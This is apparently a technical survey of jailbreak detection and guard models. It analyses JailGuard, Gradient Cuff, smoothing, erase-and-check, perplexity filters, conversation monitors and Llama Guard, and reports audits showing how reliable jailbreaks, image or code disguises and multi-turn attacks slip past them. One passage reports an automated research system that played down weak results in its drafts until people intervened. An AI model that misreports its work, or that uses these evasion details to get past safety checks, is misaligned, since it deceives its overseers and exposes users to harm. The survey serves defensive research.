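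### A jailbreak that works every time

Let p be the probability that the target model complies with one altered copy. Two copies disagree if it complies with the first and refuses the second, or the other way round. If the copies are independent, the probability of this is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 at p = 0.5, but 0.095 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. A jailbreak that works 95% of the time therefore looks as consistent as a request that the model refuses 95% of the time.

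JailGuard uses eight copies, which makes a disagreement more likely, and its extra rule catches unanimous refusals. With both taken into account, and assuming that the divergence score always separates a refusal from a harmful answer, the probabilities are:

| Chance of compliance per copy (p) | Two copies disagree | Some of eight copies disagree | All eight are refusals | JailGuard flags the prompt |
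|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 34% | 66% | almost 100% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 99% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 34% | almost 0% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 8% | almost 0% | 8% |

The last column equals 1 − p^8, because a prompt passes only if the model complies with all eight copies. SmoothLLM's strict variant, which blocks a prompt after a single refusal, has the same condition. So in this idealised case, comparing the answers' content works no better against jailbreaks than counting refusals. Comparing content does help against prompt injection, where there are no refusals to count.

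After a prompt passes, the target model answers the original. If it complies with the original at the same rate as with the copies, a harmful answer gets through with probability p^9. That is 0.2% for a jailbreak that works 50% of the time, 13% for one that works 80% of the time and 63% for one that works 95% of the time. At 13% per try, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within five tries. Attackers want reliable jailbreaks anyway, so they may beat the detector without adapting to it. Adding copies takes more compute, and even 32 of them would flag a jailbreak with p = 0.99 only 28% of the time.

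In practice, p depends on how much the alterations weaken the attack. JailGuard missed several attacks because none of the alterations in its policy exposed them. Zhang and colleagues say these were mainly milder requests, near the limit of what the model refuses. One asked for help with a smuggling scene in a story. Models tended to treat it as an ordinary writing task, so it also got past SmoothLLM.

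### Gradient Cuff: how refusals change near a prompt

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the refusal rate itself. They define a prompt's refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse it, and estimate this by sampling N answers:

f(x) = 1 − (number of answers with a refusal phrase) / N

Gradient Cuff first rejects the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, which means that most of the answers are refusals. If the prompt survives, it measures how sharply f changes close by. To do this, it adds small random vectors u_1 to u_P to the prompt's embedding (its numerical representation inside the model) and samples N answers at each new point. The estimated gradient is

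g(x) = Σ_i [(f(x + μu_i) − f(x)) / μ] · u_i

where μ sets the size of the step. The detector rejects the prompt if the length of g(x) exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues had found that the refusal loss tends to change more steeply around malicious prompts than around harmless ones.

They set the threshold using only harmless prompts, so that it rejects no more than a chosen share of them, such as 5%. A service can therefore control its false refusals directly and needs no sample attacks for this step. JailGuard's threshold, by contrast, was set using both attacks and harmless prompts.

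The tests used 100 harmful requests, six jailbreak methods and 100 harmless prompts.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B: attacks refused | Llama 2 7B: harmless prompts refused | Vicuna 7B: attacks refused | Vicuna 7B: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 2, a guard model | 76.0% | 4.0% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

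The second step helped most on Vicuna, the weaker of the two models at refusing. But the measured slope probably includes a good deal of sampling noise. The experiments used N = 10 and μ = 0.02. If the true refusal loss is 0.8 everywhere around a prompt, two estimates from ten answers each will typically differ by about 0.18, and dividing by μ gives an apparent slope of about 9. If the model always complies, the estimates are identical and the slope is zero. The second step can therefore detect inconsistent refusals at the prompt itself, even where the true slope is zero. Like JailGuard, the two steps miss a jailbreak that works every time, including at nearby points.

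The adaptive tests fit this account. Hu and colleagues adapted three of the attacks to the defence and confirmed that the adapted attacks tended to reduce the gradient. Gradient Cuff's refusal rate against PAIR on Vicuna then fell from 69.4% to 35.6%, but it hardly changed against GCG, or against PAIR on Llama 2.

With N = P = 10, a full check takes up to N(P + 1) = 110 answers, compared with eight for JailGuard. Parallel processing reduces the delay (ten times the queries took 1.3 times as long) but not the computation. The method needs access to the model's embeddings, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use it. Llama Guard 2 did about as well on Vicuna without querying the target model.

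### Semantic entropy and uniform refusals

Semantic entropy comes from research on hallucination, where a model that invents a fact often invents a different one each time. A program samples several answers to the same prompt, groups them by meaning and computes

H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If two of five answers are refusals, two comply and one hedges, H is about 1.05. If all five mean the same thing, H is 0. Used as a jailbreak detector, a high value would indicate a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow instructions. Grouping by meaning should reduce false alarms from mere differences in wording, which trouble JailGuard. Questions with many valid answers would still score high.

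"The Consistency Confound" (2025) tested this on Llama and Qwen models with harmful prompts from two benchmarks, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, and simpler measures of variation did better. In 73% to 97% of the misses, the model gave uniform, templated refusals. Better safety training would make this problem worse, since it makes refusals more predictable.

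Trehan and Chopra (2026) explain in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that language models generated nearly all of the paper's experimental design, code and text, with some human checking. The original plan was to show that semantic entropy worked, but the automated system changed the question after the first experiment failed. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewer accepted the paper for a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Reviewers objected that it tested only one variant of semantic entropy, which grouped answers by text embeddings instead of the usual method, and did not compare it with detectors that examine content. Trehan and Chopra add that early drafts played down degenerate outputs and weak statistics until people intervened. The percentages therefore need independent confirmation, though the mechanism follows from the formula.

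The 98% miss rate is also less alarming for users than it sounds, because nobody receives a harmful answer if the model refuses every time. The misses matter to a service that wants to spot attackers and suspend their accounts, but a rule like JailGuard's, which flags unanimous refusals, would catch most of them. The rule would not catch the dangerous misses, which are the prompts that the model consistently complies with.

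Sampling several answers also takes time. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) avoids the sampling by training small classifiers on the model's internal activations. These estimate the likelihood of a jailbreak in one pass, before the model writes anything. The method is inspired by semantic entropy but does not compare answers.

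### JailGuard's failures on newer models

In December 2025, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tested JailGuard on two models that accept text and images, LLaVA 1.6 7B and Qwen 2.5-VL 7B. The test set was half attacks and half harmless prompts, drawn from many sources. The paper compared JailGuard with two new detectors, KCD and MCD, which read the target model's internal activations at the end of the prompt and check whether they are closer to those of known attacks or known harmless prompts. The figures for KCD and MCD are averages over 20 runs at the most accurate of three layers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 50% is no better than chance.

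| Detector | LLaVA: accuracy | LLaVA: false alarms | LLaVA: AUROC | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: false alarms | Qwen: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 76.2% | 35.3% | 77.8% | 56.1% | 51.9% | 44.0% |
| KCD | 92.0% | 10.1% | 97.7% | 89.2% | 17.8% | 96.3% |
| MCD | 91.0% | 15.2% | 98.6% | 87.0% | 24.2% | 98.1% |

On Qwen, JailGuard scored harmless prompts higher than attacks more often than not. Zhang and colleagues advise retuning JailGuard for each system, but changing the threshold could not fix this ranking, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

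The researchers traced JailGuard's errors to three causes:

- **Repeated success.** For a request about judging people's personalities from their faces, the model complied with the copies each time. The answers covered the same topic, so their divergence was low and JailGuard passed the prompt as safe.
- **A shared refusal opening.** One copy of another prompt produced an ordinary refusal. A second copy produced the same kind of refusal, followed by the harmful content. The long common opening dominated both answers' vectors, and the divergence stayed below the threshold.
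- **Harmless variation.** Asked to read a blurred string of characters in a photo, the model gave a different reading each time. In answers this short, a few changed characters were enough to raise the alarm. Rotating the photos caused further false alarms, since a model may answer differently when a picture is on its side.

KCD and MCD have two advantages that JailGuard lacks: training on about 2,000 labelled prompts, including attacks, and access to the model's activations, which they require. They failed on jailbreaks spread over several turns until the researchers added examples of these to the training data, though five to ten examples brought a large improvement. They add at most 5.5% to the time of one pass through the model.

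The test may also have been unfair to JailGuard. The researchers, who were promoting a rival method, concede that they might not have configured JailGuard in the best way. They describe the divergence threshold but don't mention the rule that flags unanimous refusals. If they left that rule out, attacks that the model always refused would have counted as misses. They do point out that Qwen refused one type of image attack most of the time, and that JailGuard's failure to flag those prompts did no harm. But leaving out the rule would not explain the high rate of false alarms, because the rule can only add flags.

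### Judging refusals instead of similarity

A detector could label each answer as refusal or compliance, then flag the prompt when the labels differ. This would remove the false alarm on the blurred photo, because every answer was an attempt to read it. It would also help with open-ended requests, because eight different lists of names would all count as compliance. The detector would still flag borderline requests that the model sometimes refuses even when there is no attack.

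Direct labels would also solve the problem of the shared opening, if the judge reads the whole answer. A list of refusal phrases wouldn't work, because it would match the apology at the start and label both answers as refusals. *NegBLEURT Forest* (2025) proposes a method between the two approaches. It scores how closely the answers match expected refusals, using a measure that is sensitive to negation, and then runs an algorithm to find outliers. Sensitivity to negation helps because "I can help" and "I can't help" share most of their words. But a score for the whole answer could still miss a harmful passage after a long refusal.

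Using refusal labels weakens protection against prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this when they kept JailGuard's altered copies but replaced the divergence score with a list of refusal phrases and a majority vote. Recall fell from 86.1% to 41.8%, and many of the additional misses were prompt injections. Precision rose from 80.6% to 85.2%. Together with the size of the dataset, these figures imply that false alarms fell from about 14% of harmless prompts to about 5%. A service concerned mainly with jailbreaks might accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms, but one that processes CVs or emails from strangers probably would not.

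Neither method can detect an attack that succeeds every time. If the model complies with all eight copies of the prompt, the labels agree just as the texts did, and a better judge of refusals doesn't help because there are none to find. Detecting the attack then requires judging whether the answer is harmful, and a classifier that can do that reliably needs only one answer.

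## Two audits of 2026: how much the defence adds to the model

When few attacks succeed against a defended system, the defence may be working, or the target model may be refusing the attacks anyway. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should therefore judge a defence by what it adds to the model's own safety training. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025), a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than a model without such training, whichever defence was in place.

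Two audits from August 2026 measured what defences add. Pratap and colleagues tested six of them against fluent jailbreaks that circulate in public. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many of a guarded system's refusals come from the guard and how many from the model. (This is not the team that developed JailGuard.)

### A prediction for each defence

Pratap and colleagues ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation, with no outside moderation. They collected 100 single-message jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The attacker in this set-up can only query the system and doesn't know which defence it uses. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, labelled the responses, and three people checked a subset of the labels. The audit has 13,800 records across all settings of all defences.

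For each defence, the researchers wrote down the condition it depends on and asked whether a fluent jailbreak can meet it. Before looking at the data, they predicted what the results should look like if it can't. SmoothLLM, for example, needs small character changes to break the attack. If they don't, attacks should succeed at least as often as they do against the undefended model, however many copies of the prompt the defence uses.

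The test was weaker than it looks because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence. A defence could not lower the attack success rate on those models, so a prediction of no improvement was certain to hold for them. Only Granite 4.1 and Phi-4 could show a benefit. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Erase-and-check | Perplexity filter |
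|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% | 43% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% | 20% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 13.16% | 11.53% |

### Smoothing a prompt whose meaning is the attack

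With SmoothLLM set to ten copies and 10% of characters swapped, the mean success rate rose from 13.33% to 15.17%, or from 80 to 91 successes in 600 attempts. This difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.36 on the test the audit uses elsewhere).

SmoothLLM's formula predicts this lack of improvement when α, the chance that the changes to one copy break the attack, is close to zero. A model can still follow a role-play story when one in ten characters of its text is wrong.

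Attacks on Phi-4 succeeded 38% of the time with SmoothLLM and 24% without it (p ≈ 0.03). Pratap and colleagues suggest that the swaps keep the meaning but make the text less like the requests the model learned to refuse, though they did not test this. The result is one of 30 comparisons with an undefended model and would not be significant after correcting for that number. On Granite, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 49% with SmoothLLM, which is not significant even without that correction (p ≈ 0.32).

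Phi-4's result shows that its compliance is concentrated in certain prompts. If it had complied with every prompt 24% of the time, a majority vote over ten copies would have cut the success rate to about 2%.

Self-denoised smoothing masks 30% of the prompt's tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven copies made this way. Pratap and colleagues predicted that the model would rebuild the attack, because it could guess the masked parts of a role-play prompt from the rest. The attack success rate on Phi-4 rose to 36%, which is compatible with this prediction but not significant (p ≈ 0.064). On Granite, the rate halved from 56% to 28% (p < 0.001). Pratap and colleagues treat this drop as noise around the model's own tendency, but it is the audit's best evidence that a defence helped. It is also the only one of the four single-message differences they tested that would remain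 significant after the correction. They left out the 43 runs, out of 600, that had ended in software errors.

Semantic smoothing preserves a prompt's meaning, so it also preserves a fluent jailbreak, which works through its meaning. With smoothing, attack success rates rose to 62.5% on Granite and 32% on Phi-4. With 200 runs per model, neither increase is significant by the same test (p ≈ 0.28 and 0.15), so the data show no benefit from smoothing but don't establish that it does harm.

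### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check. Erase-and-check removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the defence blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose an attacker adds a suffix s of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so if the filter recognises P, the defence blocks P + s. Averaged over many harmful requests,

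P(erase-and-check flags P + s) ≥ P(the filter flags P)

This holds for any suffix of that length, including one from an attacker who knows the defence. The guarantee equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, so calculating it doesn't require running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, that accuracy was 92% on AdvBench requests. The defence let through 97% of safe prompts at d = 20.

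The suffix version needs d + 1 checks, or 21 at d = 20. If the attacker can insert one block of text anywhere, a 100-token prompt needs roughly 2,000 checks. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, removing every possible set of up to three tokens takes about 167,000 checks. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without a guarantee. One of these, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, still detected more than 90% of GCG attacks.

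A semantic jailbreak has no suffix that can be removed to leave a plain harmful request. The defence is still guaranteed to catch whatever the filter catches in the full prompt, but erasing tokens adds nothing in this case. Pratap and colleagues predicted that the success rate would not change with the amount erased, and it was 13.16% whether they erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Even removing an average of 198 tokens did not change the rate.

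In 283 of the 1,800 records, every shortened version was labelled unsafe, yet the audit counts 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If the label was the filter's verdict, erase-and-check should have blocked all 283, because it blocks a prompt when the filter flags even one version.

### The perplexity filter

For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes the perplexity

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln P(token t | the tokens before it))

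If the model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. According to figures that Pratap and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

A short odd string can barely raise this average if the rest of the prompt is long and fluent. If 380 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt scores only about 26. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tested a filter that scores short windows of text. Attacks optimised for low perplexity could almost always pass the ordinary filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The paper still calls perplexity filtering heavy-handed when used alone. One reason, given in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high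 perplexity too. That report also found that the filter worked very well on unreadable attacks but poorly on readable ones.

In the 2026 audit, the filter used ten-token windows and detected nothing in 3,000 records. All 346 successful jailbreaks passed the filter. The attacks were at least as fluent as ordinary prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most harmless traffic. But the 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, each run on six models at five thresholds. With zero detections in 100 prompts, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 4%.

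The figures for erase-and-check and the perplexity filter also raise doubt about the rest of the table. Both defences either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither can make an attack succeed more often. Yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check. This rise would be highly significant by the audit's own test (p < 0.001), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The runs probably differed in some other way, such as how the software passed the prompt to the model or how the judge labelled the answers.

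Pratap and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often against 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence than against the undefended model, and they attribute the increase to the defences. Five of the 11 involve these two filters. The increase for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM could have the same unknown cause.

### The conversation monitor

A sequential monitor reads the conversation after each turn and stops it once there is enough evidence of harm. Its developers designed it for decomposition attacks, which divide a harmful task among questions that look harmless one by one. Their framework does not specify how to add up the evidence, so the auditors chose a standard rule called CUSUM:

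G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + ℓ_i), starting from G_0 = 0

Here ℓ_i is the logarithm of how many times more likely the score for turn i is in a harmful conversation than in a harmless one. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. If every turn's score is twice as likely in a harmful conversation, each turn adds 0.69 to G, and a monitor with a threshold of 2 raises an alarm on the third turn. If every turn looks slightly more harmless than harmful, G stays at zero however long the conversation lasts.

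The second case was much more common. Of 6,000 four-turn conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor did not flag 2,220 of those (87.9%). The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where the individual questions were more suspicious.

The audit also reports a false alarm rate of 15.1%, but this figure is misleading. All the conversations seem to have been attacks, and the audit counts a conversation as clean if the model did not give in. An alarm on a failed attack is arguably correct. If such alarms are counted as correct, the monitor detected 829 of 6,000 attacks, or 13.8%, which is still poor. The total combines results from two ways of scoring turns, a keyword list and a language model, and one may have done much better than the other.

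Nobody ran these conversations without the monitor, so the 42.1% success rate doesn't show whether the monitor helped. A model that refuses single prompts can still be vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single prompts, but the attacks succeeded in 75.7% of its conversations. They succeeded in 5% of OLMo 3.1's.

### Which component refused?

Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open guard model that reads only text, in front of two models that accept both text and images, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B. The block notice was always the same message, so the researchers could count the guard's blocks by searching for it, and they used a judge model to count refusals among the other responses. The guard's share is

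blocks / (blocks + refusals by the model)

They calculated it for three conditions, with 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. In two of the conditions, the attacker disguised the request as computer code or formal logic.

| What WildGuard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share | Attack success without guard | Attack success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
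| None of the request, which was in an image | 0 | all | 0% | 8% and 60% | 7% and 59% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 39–60% | 25–48% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 39–60% | 1% |

The first condition can arise in practice, because an attacker chooses whether to send text or an image. WildGuard blocked all 100 requests sent as plain text and none when the same words were sent as an image. It also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as images, so the cause was missing input rather than misclassification.

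The model's own refusals can hide this gap. On InternVL3, 91 of the 100 responses to the image requests were refusals, even though WildGuard had blocked nothing. With GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that also reads images, all 100 were refusals, 99 of them blocks by the guard. The difference was much larger on Pixtral, which refuses far less on its own. Attacks on it succeeded 59% of the time with WildGuard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. However, GuardReasoner-VL also blocked 11% of ordinary harmless image requests and 81% of harmless ones chosen to look risky.

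A guard can have a high share without preventing much harm. WildGuard's share was 100% for undisguised text on both models. It lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 0% on Pixtral, but only from 5% to 0% on InternVL3, which would have refused most of those requests itself. Zhang and colleagues say that the share divides up refusals and does not measure harm prevented, which they assess by comparing success rates with and without the guard.

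### What the defence reads during a test

In the table's third condition, the researchers gave WildGuard the original benchmark request but gave the target model the disguised version. This can't happen in use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send it in plain words. WildGuard appeared to cut attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points when given the original request. When given the disguised version, it cut attack success by 9 to 20 points, and the reduction was significant in three of four cases.

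The same mistake can make an ineffective defence look useful. ECSO, a defence for models that accept images, asks the model whether its first answer was harmful and, if so, has it write a new one. ECSO lowered attack success by 8 to 38 points on the two models when it received the plain request, but none of the four changes in attack success was significant when it received what the attacker sent.

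Giving ECSO the plain request only at the stage that writes the new answer greatly lowered attack success on the code disguise, while giving it only to the harm check made no significant difference. When writing the new answer, the model was in effect answering the plain request, which it was much more likely to refuse than the disguised one. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the plain request would mainly help ECSO recognise harm.

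Semantic smoothing gave nearly the same results under both conditions, because it always rewrites the attacker's text. It reduced the success rate of the code disguise from 57% to 2% on InternVL3 and from 60% to 2% on Pixtral. The formal-logic disguise fell much less, from 39% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 51% to 47% on Pixtral. Pratap and colleagues found that the method didn't help against role-play prompts, which is compatible with these results because rewriting can destroy an attack that depends on a particular form but preserves one that depends on its meaning.

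The mistake is easy to make because test software often has only one field for the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose separate fields for the text the attacker sent and the original request, with the defence reading only the first. They also recommend reporting guard blocks and model refusals separately, which requires no new runs if the responses were saved. They examined the code of four other test programs and a benchmark and found that some of them would make the mistake easy, but they did not find any published results inflated by it.

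### Measuring the defence fairly

A developer should test the undefended and defended models on the same prompts, with the same settings and judge. The defence should get only the inputs it would receive in use. One undefended run per prompt is rarely enough. Phi-4's 24 successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate between about 17% and 33%, before accounting for variation between runs.

It also helps to compare the results prompt by prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their test counts only the prompts whose outcome changed, so differences in difficulty between prompts don't obscure the effect. Pratap and colleagues treated the two sets of results as independent, which usually makes a real effect harder to detect.

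The comparison needs harmless prompts as well, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. SAGE, a defence that adds safety instructions to the prompt, held attack success on three Gemini models to 8% or less when an unrelated image accompanied the prompt, but the models also refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests. Pratap and colleagues did not measure false refusals for the five single-message defences, so we can't tell from their audit whether self-denoised smoothing, which improved Granite's results, also made it refuse more harmless requests.

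Both audits used attacks that did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker could succeed more often than these rates show. The guard shares come from two fairly small models and two kinds of disguise, and would differ with other models and disguises. In a repeat of the whole experiment, though, WildGuard again blocked 28 to 30 disguised requests and 98 plain ones.

Comparing final answers also misses some harm when the model can act. Mia and colleagues tested defences on agents, which are models that plan and use tools over several steps. They found that planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when the defence successfully filtered the final answer.

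## Llama Guard and other open guard models at the input and the output

A guard model classifies the text itself, so unlike a method that compares answers, it can catch a jailbreak that works every time. Online platforms already had classifiers for moderating what people post. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that these tools were a poor fit for chat assistants, because each enforced a fixed policy and none treated classifying a user's question and classifying a model's answer as separate problems. They instead trained a language model as the classifier, and Meta released it with open weights in December 2023.

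### A policy and a conversation

Llama Guard is Llama 2 7B with further training on a single task. Its input has four parts:

- a policy, which lists numbered categories of harm and describes what each one covers
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
- the conversation
- the format of the verdict

The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the numbers of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

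Llama Guard's original policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses, and Meta trained the model on three quarters of them. Some categories had few examples, with only 89 prompts about self-harm compared with 3,915 about criminal planning.

Inan and colleagues wanted Llama Guard to apply whatever policy it was given instead of memorising a single policy, so in some training examples they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the correct verdict to "safe". A service can then change the policy by editing its text, without retraining the model.

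On the remaining quarter of the labelled prompts, Llama Guard had an average precision of 0.945 across all thresholds, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation API. This test favoured Llama Guard, because the same team had labelled its training data and the test data under the same policy. On OpenAI's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with a few examples added to each category. OpenAI's API scored 0.856.

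### Later versions and competitors

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes the version released in April 2025, a 12-billion-parameter model that accepts images as well as text. Its policy has 14 harm categories, including privacy, defamation, elections and abuse of tools that run code. Meta tested it as an output guard on an in-house dataset, giving each category equal weight.

| Material | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Change in detection since Llama Guard 3 |
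|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 points |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 points |
| One image | 41% | 9% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | +20 points |

False alarms would probably be rarer in everyday use, because most answers there are more obviously harmless than those in a safety test. But nearly a third of the harmful English outputs went undetected.

Other companies have since released open guards. Qwen (2025), the model team at Alibaba, introduced Qwen3Guard, which gives levels of risk as well as categories. In *Introducing Shieldstral*, Mistral AI presents a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images and claims that it outperforms models up to seven times its size. Guards are also now used in larger systems. SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* reports that Meta released Llama Guard 4 together with LlamaFirewall,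 a tool for coordinating several guard models.

### Choosing a threshold

Llama Guard's score s is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first token of its verdict. A service blocks the text if s reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so the choice depends on the cost of each error. If s is an accurate probability of harm, a miss costs C_m and a false refusal costs C_f, blocking is cheaper when

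s · C_m > (1 − s) · C_f, which means s > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false refusal, the threshold should be 1%.

In live traffic, however, s is likely to overstate the probability of harm, because nearly half of Llama Guard's training prompts were harmful. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds in traffic = s / (1 − s) · (average odds in traffic / average odds in training)

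If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a prompt that scores 0.99 has only about a 10% chance of being harmful, and one that scores 0.5 has about a 0.1% chance. This assumes that the scores were accurate on the training mix and that only the share of harmful prompts has changed. A service can avoid these assumptions by setting the threshold on a sample of its own harmless traffic, as Gradient Cuff does.

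### Before or after the target model

An input guard adds little delay, because it can run before the target model or alongside it. If it blocks a prompt before the model starts, the service also saves the computation needed to generate an answer. But the guard has to predict the target model's response from the prompt alone. A question about poisons might lead to dangerous instructions, first-aid advice or a refusal, and blocking it prevents harm only in the first case.

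An output guard checks the target model's answer before the user sees it, so the model can still answer a risky question safely. In some of its internal tests, Meta found that input filtering reduced harmful answers more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta gives no figures for this comparison.

The main drawback of an output guard is delay. If the target model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and a guard that needs the whole answer keeps the user waiting that long for the first word. Checking after every 50 tokens cuts the wait to about one second but requires ten checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the guard would interrupt almost 10% of harmless answers. The real figure should be lower, because successive checks read much of the same text. Qwen promotes Qwen3Guard for this kind of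 real-time checking.

Disguised text can mislead a guard at the input or the output. WildGuard missed most of the requests disguised as code or formal logic, and an output guard can fail in the same way if the target model writes its answer in code or a cipher. An answer can also look harmless without the question. This is why Llama Guard receives the whole conversation and why Anthropic later built Constitutional Classifiers that classify the prompt and response together.

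### False refusals from two guards

Many services use both positions and let either guard block. If the input guard wrongly blocks a share f_in of harmless requests and the output guard would wrongly block a share f_out, the total is

f_total = f_in + f_out − f_both

where f_both is the share that both would block. With 1% each, f_both lies between 0 and 1%, so the two guards refuse between 1% and 2% of harmless requests. The total is 1% if they make exactly the same mistakes, 2% if they never make the same one, and 1.99% if their mistakes are independent. A service that wants to be sure of staying below 1% can allow each guard 0.5%. The target model's own false refusals come on top of this.

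Two guards that each catch 90% of attacks catch between 90% and 100% together, depending on how often they miss the same ones. The pair catches the most attacks when the guards miss different ones, and it blocks the fewest harmless requests when their false positives overlap.

### Jailbreaks tested against the whole pipeline

Most jailbreak studies report how often an attack succeeds against the target model alone. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, also checked whether the attacks would get past a guard at the input and the output. They collected 417 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They ran ten jailbreak methods against seven target models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the attacks succeeded.

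The six filters were Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation API, PromptGuard, InjecGuard, GradSafe and o3. PromptGuard and InjecGuard are small detectors of malicious prompts, GradSafe examines a model's gradients, and o3 is a general reasoning model that was asked whether the text was harmful. The paper describes the original Llama Guard but links to Llama Guard 3, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

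The table shows the results for Llama Guard with Mistral 7B, the target model on which many of the attacks worked best. TAP, like PAIR, has a second language model write the jailbreaks. Adaptive uses the target model's token probabilities, ReNeLLM hides the request in a harmless-looking task, and CodeChameleon presents it as an encrypted coding problem.

| Attack | Success against the model alone | Prompts flagged | Responses flagged | Neither flagged |
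|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% |
| PAIR | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% |
| Adaptive | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 85% | 87% | 7% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 43% | 74% | 20% |

The last column is an upper limit on attack success with the guard in place, because it also counts attempts that passed the guard but failed to get a harmful answer. TAP's success rate would therefore fall from 98% to at most 8%. The output guard mattered most against CodeChameleon, whose encrypted prompts were hard to recognise. Against TAP, the guard caught more prompts than responses, even though nearly all of those responses were harmful, so a guard can miss harmful text even when it checks that text directly.

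Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one of the six filters can detect nearly every jailbreak method they tested. PromptGuard makes this easy, because it flagged almost everything. The researchers also gave the filters ordinary requests with no jailbreak added:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
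| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

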